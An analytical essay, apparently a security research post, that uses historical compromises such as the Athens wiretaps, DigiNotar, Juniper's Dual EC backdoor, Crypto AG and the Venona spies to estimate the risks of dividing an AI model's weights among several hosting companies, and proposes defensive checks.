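| Athens wiretaps | 4 August 2004 | 24 January 2005: undelivered texts | 4 March 2005 (212 days) | 2 February 2006 (547 days) | Malfunction |
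| Salt Typhoon | Not established | Not known | By October 2024 | 13 November 2024 | Official and company investigations |
| Cambridge Five | 1934 | 1945: Volkov's offer to defect | 1951 to 1964 | In stages, Blunt in 1979 | Decrypted messages and confessions |
| Fuchs | 1941 | Reports that he was a communist | 1949 | 1950 (over 8 years) | Decrypted messages |
| Hall | 1944 | None known | 1950 | Mid-1990s (about 50 years) | Decrypted messages |
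| Ames | April 1985 | 1985: lost agents | 1993 | February 1994 (nearly 9 years) | Bank deposits |
| Hanssen | 1979 | 1990: brother-in-law's report | Late 2000 | February 2001 (over 21 years) | Material from the KGB's file |

For the thefts, the clock starts when the money left, so the figures leave out any time the intruders had already spent inside.

Early discovery by insiders may not protect the people at risk. DigiNotar found forged certificates on 19 July 2011, but the browser queries that investigators used to count victims in Iran began on 30 July. The whole recorded attack took place after the company knew of the break-in and before the public did. If DigiNotar had announced the break-in at once, browser makers could have blocked its certificates before the attack started.

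### Undelivered text messages in Athens

On 24 January 2005 the intruders in Vodafone Greece's exchanges updated their software. The update interfered with text messages from another operator, and the undelivered messages set off an automatic failure report. According to Prevelakis and Spinellis, the fault seemed unusual but fairly innocent, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to diagnose it.

The exchanges regularly saved copies of their own programs and data. Ericsson's engineers examined these copies and found two areas of memory containing the tapped phone numbers, then the programs that used them. The intruders had altered the commands that technicians used to inspect a running exchange, but this didn't hide the taps from someone reading a saved copy elsewhere. Investigators used older copies to work out when the taps had been active.

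This evidence had been accumulating since August, but nobody had a reason to read it until the messages failed. More capable intruders might also have kept their software out of the saved copies. The Greek government told the public on 2 February 2006, 335 days after Ericsson warned Vodafone.

### A list of keys inside Chrome

DigiNotar had a daily check that compared the certificates it had issued with its administrative records. Hoogstraaten and colleagues report that the check had stopped working and revealed a mismatch once it was running again on 19 July. The first forged certificate was nine days old by then, so a working check might have caught it almost immediately. Staff found more forgeries on 20 and 27 July and consulted an outside security firm. By the end of the month they believed they had contained the incident, but they had missed a certificate for Google.

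Most browsers would accept a certificate for Google from any authority they trusted. Google's browser, Chrome, also had a built-in list of acceptable keys for Google's sites. It rejected any certificate for those sites that did not lead back to one of these keys, even if a trusted authority had signed it. This technique is called certificate pinning.

On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted Chrome's warning on a Google support forum, and other people soon reported the same warning. The German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar the next day. The company learned about the most damaging forgery from outsiders, 41 days after it had detected the break-in.

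Pinning worked because the user's computer had information that DigiNotar could not change. But it protected only sites whose keys were built into Chrome, so Chrome would not have given the warning if the attackers had impersonated any other site.

### Eight years of warnings about Dual EC

In 2007, the Microsoft cryptographers Shumow and Ferguson described a possible backdoor in Dual EC, a random number generator that Juniper put into its firewalls a year later. They correctly showed what someone could do with a certain secret number, but not that anyone had it, so the danger was easy to treat as theoretical.

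The leaks of September 2013 made the suspicion of a backdoor in Dual EC much harder to dismiss, and NIST withdrew its recommendation of the algorithm. Juniper responded in October with a notice assuring customers that ScreenOS used the company's own constant, Q, instead of the standard one. Checkoway and colleagues point out that this was no longer true, because the intruder had already replaced Juniper's Q. If Juniper had compared the constant in a current release with the original before publishing the notice, it could have found the tampering 26 months earlier than it did.

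Juniper announced on 17 December 2015 that an internal code review had found unauthorised code, but declined to give further details of the intrusion. Outside researchers immediately began examining its software and soon found that constants had been altered. Customers had had the altered releases for more than three years and could have found the change by comparing them with an older release, but few people compare constants in firewall software without a reason.

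### The arrest of Hans Bühler

Crypto AG's exposure began when its engineers noticed that the company preferred weak ciphers. The chief executive, Heinz Wagner, once told a few of them that the company "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". According to The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century*, a reprint of the Washington Post's investigation, this quietened them because they assumed that the German government had imposed restrictions, which was partly true.

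In April 1986, after the bombing of a discotheque in West Berlin, President Reagan described messages between Libya and its embassy in East Berlin in enough detail to reveal that the United States could read them. The News International reports that Iran knew Libya used Crypto AG's machines and grew more concerned about its own. Iranian officials questioned Hans Bühler, the company's salesman, but he did not know who owned the company.

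Iran arrested Bühler in March 1992, on the 18th according to Der Spiegel (1996). Crypto Museum's *Hans Bühler* gives good reasons to doubt that Iran had discovered the secret. Iran accused him of spying, bribery, illegal contacts and illegal use of alcohol, but never mentioned rigged machines. The CIA later thought that Iran had probably seized him to bargain for an Iranian held in Switzerland over the killing of a former prime minister. If so, the arrest had little to do with the operation, although no other event endangered it more.

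Interrogators questioned Bühler three times a day for nine months. The BND secretly paid his entire $1 million bail after the White House stopped the CIA from paying half. He returned home in January 1993 believing that his employer, Crypto AG, had done too little for him, and the company dismissed him on 10 March. A journalist had slipped a telephone number into his pocket at the airport. Bühler rang it a week later and reached Peter Frutiger, the former head of research, whom the company had dismissed exactly 16 years before Bühler.

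By early 1994 Bühler was claiming that the BND owned Crypto AG through Germany's federal property office, which was very close to the truth. That March, the journalist Res Strehle published a book about the affair, and Swiss and Austrian television broadcast the allegations, with Frutiger appearing in silhouette and his voice disguised.

The new chief executive, Michael Grupe, replied on the programme that the German and Swiss governments bought his machines and would never do so if they had rigged them. His reply sounded convincing, although the company could supply secure versions to favoured governments. Strehle's book also lost credibility because it raised unsupported suspicions about the death of Boris Hagelin's son. Frutiger became frightened under police questioning and denied that the silhouette was his. Another engineer, who had worked for Crypto AG for 27 years, said he had proof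 of manipulation but couldn't produce it because of a confidentiality agreement.

Crypto AG obtained a restraining order against Bühler and then sued him. The CIA hoped to prolong the case until he ran out of money or energy. This was risky, because in July 1995 the court required the company to prove that intelligence services had never manipulated its machines. But in September Bühler broke the restraining order by talking to the Baltimore Sun, and the company used this to obtain a settlement. He declared that his accusations were groundless and agreed to pay 100,000 Swiss francs each time he spoke to the press again.

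The Baltimore Sun published its article on 10 December 1995, citing minutes of the 1975 meeting at Motorola. *Balto Sun Followup* (1995), a mailing-list message, summarises Crypto AG's reply that the allegations were "old hearsay" going back 25 years or more. The CIA and BND had bought the company about 25 years before the article appeared.

On 11 February 2020, German, Swiss and American journalists confirmed the compromise by publishing what they had learned from leaked histories from the CIA and BND, which had owned Crypto AG. The Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found supporting documents in a Cold War bunker, although people had initially thought all the evidence was gone. Crypto AG had sold its product range in January 2018, so the revelations came too late to affect its sales. Bühler had died in July 2018.

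### Why customers kept buying

Schneier recalled in *NSA Backdoors in Crypto AG Ciphering Machines* (January 2008) that European newspapers had covered the story about ten years earlier. According to the report he quoted, Crypto AG still had customers in 130 countries.

Customers had trouble testing their suspicions. The claim that the machines transmitted their keys with the messages came from a widely read 1998 article, but Crypto Museum rejects it for all but one model. A customer who searched the transmissions of any other model for its key would have found nothing and might have concluded that the whole story was false.

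Official inquiries made the uncertainty worse. The head of the Swiss federal police reported in December 1994 that there were no grounds for further investigation. For years the authorities refused journalists' requests to publish the results, according to Crypto Museum. Governments that distrusted their machines therefore could not examine the evidence, and any that wanted to keep them could cite the closed investigation.

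A weak machine could also still be useful, because Crypto AG's ciphers protected messages against most eavesdroppers, and a government might worry more about its neighbours than about the United States. When the Argentine navy found a weakness in 1979, it mainly wanted the ability to attack neighbouring countries' messages and a promise that Crypto AG would not tell those countries about the flaw.

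The Daily Herald reports that the Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected its ties to the West. They could act on this suspicion because they did not depend on Western suppliers. Smaller countries that left Crypto AG often had to choose another company influenced by the same intelligence services.

The suspicion led some employees to look for other jobs after Bühler contacted them, and the affair helped persuade the BND to leave. The effect on sales is harder to determine, because the company had its first year without a profit in 1987, well before the arrest, and more countries were starting to make their own equipment.

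### Venona and the Soviet agents

Colleagues vouched for several of the Soviet spies, but codebreakers could read about them in Soviet intelligence telegrams. In 1943 the US Army began working on messages between Moscow and Soviet missions abroad, a project later called Venona. Soviet clerks enciphered the telegrams with one-time pads, a paper version of the one-time tape, but codebreakers could read some of them because the pads' makers had printed thousands of pages in duplicate in 1942.

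Reusing a pad page was dangerous because it let a codebreaker remove the pad numbers without knowing them. If the letters are numbered from A = 0 to Z = 25, one clerk enciphers BOMB (1, 14, 12, 1) by adding the pad numbers 5, 20, 9 and 17, modulo 26, and gets 6, 8, 21 and 18. Another uses the same page for CODE (2, 14, 3, 4) and gets 7, 8, 12 and 21. A codebreaker subtracts the second message from the first, again modulo 26, which cancels out the pad numbers and leaves 25, 0, 9 and 23. If the codebreaker guesses that the second word is CODE, adding its numbers to this result gives 1, 14, 12 and 1, or BOMB. A wrong guess would usually produce nonsense.

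The actual codebreaking was much slower, because the clerks had first replaced words with numbers from a codebook and people's names with cover names. The codebreakers eventually read about 3,000 telegrams, many only in part and years after Moscow received them. Telegrams from 1944 helped identify Fuchs in 1949 and Maclean in 1951. One clue to Maclean was that the source had travelled from Washington to New York, where his pregnant wife was staying.

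The United States kept some of Venona's discoveries secret for decades to protect the project. The FBI suspected Hall by 1950, but he did not confess, and using the telegrams in court would have revealed that the United States could read them. The public learned of his role only after the government released the telegrams in the mid-1990s. By then Moscow had known about the project for over 40 years, first from a spy among the codebreakers and later from Philby.

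Hanssen's exposure also depended on a Russian source, who in 2000 sold the FBI part of the KGB's file on its anonymous agent, including a recording of his voice. Investigators expected to hear the CIA officer they had wrongly suspected, but recognised Hanssen. In Ames's case, by contrast, the CIA's own investigators noticed that his large bank deposits followed his meetings with a Soviet official.

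### Missing money and copied secrets

The cryptocurrency thefts were among the quickest compromises in the table to be discovered, because owners or customers soon notice missing money. Even the Ronin theft went unnoticed for only six days. The copying of a key or message is harder to notice because the owner still has the original.

A spy also has a reason to keep the victim using a weak system, whereas a thief needs to take the money only once. The flaw in Coldcard's 2021 update became widely known when thieves began emptying wallets in 2026. If someone had found it earlier and only recorded the likely keys, the owners would have had no sign of it.

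Bitfinex knew in August 2016 that its bitcoin had been stolen, but US agents did not arrest Ilya Lichtenstein until 2022. It is still unclear how he obtained the second signature.

Researchers can detect some secret weaknesses by watching a system from outside. Checkoway and colleagues cite a random-number flaw in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, that was detected this way. The same approach would have failed with the altered ScreenOS because its output looked as random as before.

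Discovery usually came from evidence left by something the adversary had to do besides eavesdropping. In Athens that was a software update, and in Iran the attackers had to present a forged certificate to each victim's browser. Soviet intelligence had to pay Ames and report to Moscow. An adversary who can record traffic and decrypt it elsewhere, as at Juniper, takes fewer steps that could leave evidence.

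### What a public log can expose

After the DigiNotar attack, engineers at Google developed Certificate Transparency so that forged website certificates would leave public evidence. Several organisations run logs of certificates that anyone can read. A certificate authority submits a certificate to a log, and the log's operator returns a signed timestamp as a promise to publish it, normally within a day. Chrome and some other browsers reject new website certificates that don't have timestamps from at least two logs.

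The logs are append-only, so an operator can add entries but cannot secretly remove or alter them. The operator calculates a short number, or fingerprint, for each certificate and combines these numbers in pairs until only one is left.

Suppose four certificates have the fingerprints 10, 20, 30 and 40. To combine two numbers, the operator multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 5 and adds the results, modulo 101. The first pair gives 130, or 29, and the second pair gives 290, or 88. Combining 29 and 88 gives 527, or 22, which the operator signs and publishes. If the operator later replaces the third certificate with one whose fingerprint is 31, the final number becomes 37. Anyone who kept the signed 22 can prove that the list has changed. (It would be easy to find a replacement that still gives 22 in this example, but real logs use functions for which nobody knows how to do this.)

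You can check one entry without the whole list. If you have the third certificate and the numbers 40 and 29, you can repeat the calculation and get 22. To check an entry in a log of a billion certificates, you need only about 30 such numbers. The operator can prove in a similar way that a longer list begins with all the old entries.

Google can therefore watch the logs for certificates it did not order. If browsers had required timestamps in 2011, the intruder would have had to log the false Google certificate or see those browsers reject it. Google could have found a logged forgery within about a day of 10 July, when DigiNotar's server signed it. The Gmail user's warning came 49 days after the signing.

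The logs do not prevent an authority from issuing a false certificate, and they expose one only if someone who knows the site's real certificates checks the logs. An attack on a few people could be over within hours. The logs also do not show whether someone has stolen the private key of a genuine certificate, whether an authority has a secret owner, or whether an eavesdropper is decrypting traffic. They do not cover the email certificates that TrustCor issued.

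A dishonest log operator could show a victim one list and everyone else another. Observers can catch this only if they compare the signed numbers they receive. Requiring timestamps from logs run by different operators makes the trick harder, if those operators are independent in practice.

### The compromises nobody has found

The times in the table come only from discovered compromises, which makes discovery look faster than it is. Suppose ten compromises began in 2016, and five are discovered after one year and five after 30. Someone counting in 2026 would see only the first five and calculate an average of one year, when the true average is 15.5 years.

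The Athens wiretaps could easily have gone undiscovered. On 11 February 2005, before anyone had identified the intruders' software, a routine upgrade erased it from one of the exchanges. If the text messages had not failed and later upgrades had erased the software from the other exchanges too, the taps might have ended without anyone learning of them.

Even for the known cases, the recorded start date of the compromise is often too late. Juniper's is the date of the first altered release, but the intruder must have gained access to the source code before that.

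The sample is also biased toward famous cases. Writers return to Crypto AG partly because its secret lasted half a century, whereas a company that stops an intruder within a week may never disclose it. The sample is small, and its cases are not all independent, since governments have attributed three of the thefts to North Korea. Averaging Crypto AG's 49 years with Ronin's six days would be misleading because the result would be far from both.

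## What do the cases predict for companies that would hold parts of a model's weights?

Suppose an AI developer splits a model's weights into three shares, all of which are needed to rebuild the model, and gives one to each of three hosting companies. Each company has a chance *p* of losing its share to an adversary in a given year. If the losses are independent, the adversary gets all three shares with a chance of *p*³. There is also a chance *c* that a common cause, such as a hidden owner or a flaw in shared software, defeats all three companies at once. The total risk is the chance of the common cause plus the chance that all three fail separately in a year without it:

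*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*³

The table uses illustrative values of 5% for *p* and 1% for *c*.

| Custodians who must all fail | Yearly risk if failures are independent | Yearly risk with a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.95% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.00% |

Dividing the weights helps, because a single host would lose them in at least 5% of years. But most of the benefit comes from the second custodian, and adding more than three would barely reduce the risk further. With three custodians, halving *c* would cut the risk to 0.51%, lower than any number of extra custodians could bring it.

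Extra custodians also slow the model down. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports that, in tests of multi-party computation on small neural networks, going from two parties to four made calculations at least 3.9 times slower, even without network delays.

A common cause may make each break-in easier without defeating everyone outright, as router flaws did at the American phone carriers. Suppose *p* is 1% in nine years out of ten and 41% in the tenth, because somebody has found a flaw in equipment that all three hosts use. The average *p* is still 5%, but the average chance of losing all three shares is 0.69%, about 55 times the 0.0125% in the table. Better attack tools could also raise the risk at every host at once. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources.

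If the custodians never refresh their shares, an adversary can copy one this year and the others later. Over ten years, each custodian has about a 40% chance of losing its share at some point, and the chance that all three do is about 6.5%. If they refresh the shares every year, this falls to about 0.12%, but the common cause would still have a 9.6% chance of occurring at least once in those ten years.

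### Why the cases do not give a value for *c*

Estimating *c* requires dividing the number of joint failures by the total number of years that comparable systems had been running. Five failures in 500 system-years would give 1%, and five in 50,000 would give 0.01%. The number of system-years is unknown because nobody has counted the systems that lost nothing.

The number of failures is also unreliable. Studying famous cases makes joint failure look more common than it is, undiscovered cases make it look rarer, and there is no way to tell which error is larger. Crypto AG and DigiNotar should not count as joint failures, because each was a failure of one trusted party.

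The value of *c* affects how many custodians are worth paying for. If *c* were 0.01%, the yearly risk would be 0.26% with two custodians and about 0.02% with three, so the third would be worth its cost. If *c* were 1%, a third custodian would make little difference to the risk.

*p* is also uncertain. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, asked experts how easily different kinds of attackers could steal weights, and averaged their opinions. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, counts 38 methods of attack in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Expert judgment can help rank those methods, but it does not give a yearly probability for a particular host.

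### How weights differ from the older secrets

| | Diplomatic messages | Cryptocurrency keys | Certificate keys | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to states | High | High for a state that needs money | High for surveillance | High, probably rising |
| Can the owner see the loss? | Rarely | Yes, when the money goes | Only if somebody notices a forgery | Perhaps during copying, rarely afterwards |
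| Can the owner reverse it? | No | Sometimes, in part | Partly, by revoking certificates | No |
| How long is the secret useful? | Often years | Until the money moves | Until browsers reject the key | Probably months to a few years |
| Can the owner inspect the custodian? | Hardly at Crypto AG | Customers seldom could | Through audits | Yes, if the contract allows it |

States have good reason to want weights. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief gets the trained model without paying those costs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements for the highest of RAND's five security levels and assumes an adversary comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The cases involving intelligence services are therefore a better guide than ordinary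 theft, although North Korea's alleged role in the cryptocurrency thefts suggests that the two categories can overlap.

Copying weights should be easier to notice than copying most historical secrets, because the file is so much larger than, for example, a bitcoin key, which fits on a scrap of paper. A two-terabyte model would take about 27 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If a hardware device limited outgoing data to one gigabyte a day, the same copy would take about five and a half years. Thiergart and colleagues recommend such a limit because it works even if nobody notices the attempt.

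But size gives less protection against the custodian itself. A hosting company can copy its share onto another disk in the same building without sending anything past the limit. If the developer divides only the encryption key, each share is tiny. The thief would still need the encrypted file, but the hosts may all have that already.

Nobody can take weights back once someone has copied them. RAND noted that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked. Those leaks soon became public knowledge because the files circulated online, but an intelligence service would have good reason to keep its copy secret.

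Stolen weights lose some of their value quickly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a competitor could match a three-year-old model with about 1/23 of the original computing power. This is one reason not to use the half-century that Crypto AG was compromised as the timescale for weights. It also means that a thief might prefer to steal the methods instead of the model. Splitting the weights among hosts does not protect the methods, because employees know them.

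A developer can choose its hosts and negotiate the right to inspect them, which few of Crypto AG's customers could do. A dispute over Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge how well such arrangements work. The blog post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* claims that weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, replied in the comments that its safeguards covered every cloud environment, but that he could not discuss specific partnerships. The critic then asked whether executives at Google, Microsoft or Amazon could extract the weights if they wanted to. The same question matters when a model's weights are divided among hosts, because a host's management can override much of what its security staff set up.

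### Does anyone run a frontier model from divided weights?

No frontier company is publicly known to divide a model's weights among companies, and the published computing overheads make it unlikely. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems that run language models on encrypted or divided data. The largest conventional model to get full cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, a record that has stood since 2024, while leading models have passed a trillion.

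Das and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to run a model of 70 billion parameters. A normal server produces a token (a word or part of one) in tens of milliseconds. The method that divides the calculation among three parties would need about 27 minutes per token, or nearly two days for an answer of 100 tokens. The fastest method would need about 115 seconds, plus some 20 minutes to deliver 1.4 terabytes of single-use keys for each query. It is faster partly because an additional party, called a dealer, prepares those keys, and the dealer must not collude either.

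These figures are extrapolations from smaller models, and the systems use different hardware and assumptions. The figures may also be too low for dividing a model's weights among companies, because many of the systems only protect a user's prompt from a company that still has its own weights in full. Das and colleagues note that calculations have a higher overhead when the weights are divided too.

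Multi-party computation also conflicts with limits on outgoing data. With the interactive methods, the custodians would exchange 18 to 58 gigabytes per token for a model whose weights take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. They would therefore send each other as much data as the model contains every three to eight tokens. A limit low enough to stop theft would also stop the computation, and because the legitimate traffic looks random, a monitor could hardly tell whether a custodian was also sending out its share of the weights.

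There are cheaper ways to spread or protect a model, but they are not equivalent:

- Different companies can each run some of the model's layers. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, include this among the ways of delivering AI services. Each company can read its own layers, so this is more like tearing a letter in half than sharing a secret.
- Some schemes shuffle or partly hide the weights without full encryption. Das and colleagues report that researchers have recovered weights from schemes that relied on shuffling.
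- A secure enclave, a protected area inside a chip, can keep the host's software from reading the weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites tests in which this added less than 7% to the cost. The developer then depends on the chip's maker. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the makers' security promises exclude physical attacks, which a host is well placed to carry out.

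Frontier companies do divide the authority to use the weights. Anthropic's published history of its safety policy (2026) describes plans from 2024 to require several people to approve access to weights and to make that access temporary. Anthropic's 2025 report on its ASL-3 security standard lists two-party authorisation and limits on outgoing data. These measures help against a single careless or dishonest employee, but they would not stop an intruder who can bypass the approval step, as one did at DigiNotar.

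The ASL-3 standard is meant to stop non-state attackers. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-controlled insiders from the standard, so it would not have covered an employee like Aldrich Ames. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the 2026 rewrite of the policy still commits the company to at least ASL-3 protection for models that cross its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a Substack commentary, places frontier companies at roughly the third of RAND's five levels, though this is an outsider's estimate.

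Thiergart and colleagues would keep each working copy of the weights in one heavily guarded building instead of spreading shares of it across companies. This avoids the overhead of computing on shares, but it leaves one organisation in charge.

### Four predictions that developers could test

If divided weights are ever stolen, the culprit will probably be a hidden owner, an intruder or an intelligence service, rather than custodians' managers who agreed to pool their shares. WoSign owned StartCom outright, and Western intelligence services gained influence over cipher-machine makers one company at a time. No known joint compromise involved two independently owned custodians deciding by themselves to combine a customer's secrets. This prediction is tentative because such agreements may just be easier to hide, and even a few confirmed cases would undermine it. For now, a developer that relies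 on a contract forbidding collusion is guarding against the least documented of these dangers.

Some developers that hire several custodians will end up with the same operator behind more than one of them. Multichain's node operators all depended on one cloud account, and supposedly separate VPN brands shared passwords. Few companies can host a very large model, so a specialist custodian might well rent machines from a cloud provider that already holds another share. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) simulated up to 63 parties on 11 Alibaba Cloud servers. That is a normal way to measure speed, but anyone who controlled the servers could have read every share. A developer can test this prediction by asking each custodian who can reset its machines, install its updates and restore its backups, and checking whether any two custodians give the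 same name.

Someone who copies all the shares may go unnoticed for years, as the intruder at Juniper did. Developers could hire a team to copy test shares from every custodian and measure how long it takes anyone to report the copying. Anthropic's 2024 plans included planting fake weights as bait, which could catch an intruder searching through files, but a custodian's secret owner could learn which files are real and avoid the bait.

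Attackers will probably target the software that all the custodians use before they try to steal the shares one by one. The attackers at Bybit altered one website and got every signature they needed. The custodians of a divided model would need compatible software and would probably get it from the developer, so a single malicious update could make every machine send its share to the same address. To test this, a developer could give one team initial access to the update system and another team initial access to one custodian, and see which obtains a test model first. If the second team usually won, the developer would have reason to spend more on securing the individual custodians.

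### Reasons to expect a better record

#### Modern auditing

Auditors now have much better tools than Crypto AG's customers did. Certificate logs make forgeries visible, and ten months after StartCom was sold, Mozilla established who owned it. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to produce cryptographic proof of the software they are running. A developer could then check a host's machines remotely, which would make it much harder to install altered software secretly.

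Such proof identifies the chip and its software, but not the owner of the hosting company or the motives of whoever approved the software. Audits can also miss problems within their scope, as they did at DigiNotar and Juniper. Better auditing should therefore lower *c*, but mainly for the causes that leave technical evidence.

#### The short life of a model

If a stolen model is out of date within two or three years, a compromise that takes 20 years to discover may do much less harm than Crypto AG did. This argument is strong when the developer is worried about losing its lead over competitors, but weaker for dangerous abilities, because a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after better models appear.

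It also assumes that the adversary steals only one model. A hidden owner would receive its share of every new model as the developer released it. Crypto AG's owners kept receiving new messages, so they did not need any single message to stay valuable for decades. And the first few months could matter most if, as Thiergart and colleagues fear, a stolen model could speed up the thief's own AI research.

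#### Contracts and inspections

A large developer can make inspection a condition of doing business, and hosts that refused would risk losing an important customer. The developer could also demand the names of the hosts' owners and suppliers. Companies that sold cipher machines to dozens of governments had less reason to let any one government inspect them.

But inspectors depend on what the custodian shows them. WoSign gave Mozilla false answers, and Swiss police could not identify Crypto AG's owners even with legal powers. Some protections also depend on the host's cooperation. Zhou and colleagues assessed 50 defences for AI services and found that customers could not by themselves adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider. Those customers mostly want to protect their data, but a developer that rents machines would depend on its host in much the same way.

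#### Systems with no known failure

Many systems that divide trust have apparently never failed. One of the best documented of these protects the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. Computers use signatures made with this key to check that directory entries are genuine.

Two organisations split the work. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), the American company Verisign prepares a file of the public keys that need signatures for the next quarter and sends it to IANA, part of the non-profit ICANN, a month or two before a formal signing ceremony. IANA publishes records of these ceremonies, and Foley announced those of the 60th in *Root DNSSEC KSK Ceremony 60 Materials* (2026).

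Participants in the root key ceremonies follow a script and report departures from it. In LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing*, an officer who had taken part for two years said one ceremony was the first in that time without exceptions to the script. The reported exceptions are reassuring, because a record without any would be harder to believe. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, by Wessels and Arends, says the current replacement of the root key has gone smoothly, though they work for Verisign and ICANN.

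The system still has shared dependencies. ICANN reports that the pandemic temporarily forced people to attend the ceremonies remotely, and that switching to new hardware security modules required creating the new key. The organisers plan to rely on that key alone from 11 October 2026.

Sixty quarterly ceremonies span about 15 years. A system with a 1% chance of failing each year would have an 86% chance of getting through 15 years without a failure, and one with an 18% yearly risk would still have about a 5% chance. The clean record therefore rules out a very high risk, but it is too short to tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk. Clean records from a hundred similar systems over the same period would make a yearly risk above about 0.2% unlikely, although any undiscovered theft would still be counted as a success.

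The root key is also much easier to protect than weights. The organisers need it only at the ceremonies and can keep it offline in between, much as DigiNotar's CCV smartcard reportedly stayed in a vault. A model that serves customers all day can't be kept offline. The root key is more like a divided encryption key that the custodians need only when they install a new model.

### Checks that the cases support

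Adding custodians soon stops helping, so most of the worthwhile checks reduce the chance that a single cause compromises several custodians. None of these checks would have caught every case.

| Check | Case that supports it | What could still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each custodian's ownership to named people, and repeat after any sale | WoSign and StartCom | Owners hidden behind intermediaries, as at Crypto AG |
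| Require separate administrators, cloud accounts and update systems | Multichain, DigiNotar | One service with agents at several custodians |
| Keep logs outside the custodian's control | DigiNotar, Bitfinex | Copying that the logs do not record |
| Limit outgoing data, and don't let the custodian raise the limit alone | Bitfinex | An employee who carries out a disk |
| Use equipment from different manufacturers | Coldcard | A part that both manufacturers buy from the same supplier |
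| Compare every software release with an independent copy | Juniper | A flaw that was there from the start |
| Give temporary permissions an expiry date | Ronin | Misuse before that date |
| Refresh the shares regularly | Cairncross's moves between institutions | An owner who receives the new shares |

Thiergart and colleagues already include some of these checks in their draft. They recommend encrypting every connection between buildings with two devices in series, each from a different supplier. Their reviews of suppliers cover foreign ownership, control and influence. Where a market has too few suppliers for real diversity, they say the developer should look for other safeguards. That exception could easily apply to AI chips.

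Separate administrators and outside logs are probably the best place to start, because they cost far less than multi-party computation and would help even if one company held all the weights. Ownership checks are also cheap, but a developer would have to repeat them, since StartCom was a separate company until WoSign bought it.

Private companies would find it harder to protect against recruited employees. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the strictest measures for protecting research methods. But if the same government vets the staff of every custodian, it could gain influence over all of them. A developer worried only about foreign spies might accept that, but one that also wants protection from its own government would need at least one custodian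 that this government cannot vet, order or buy.
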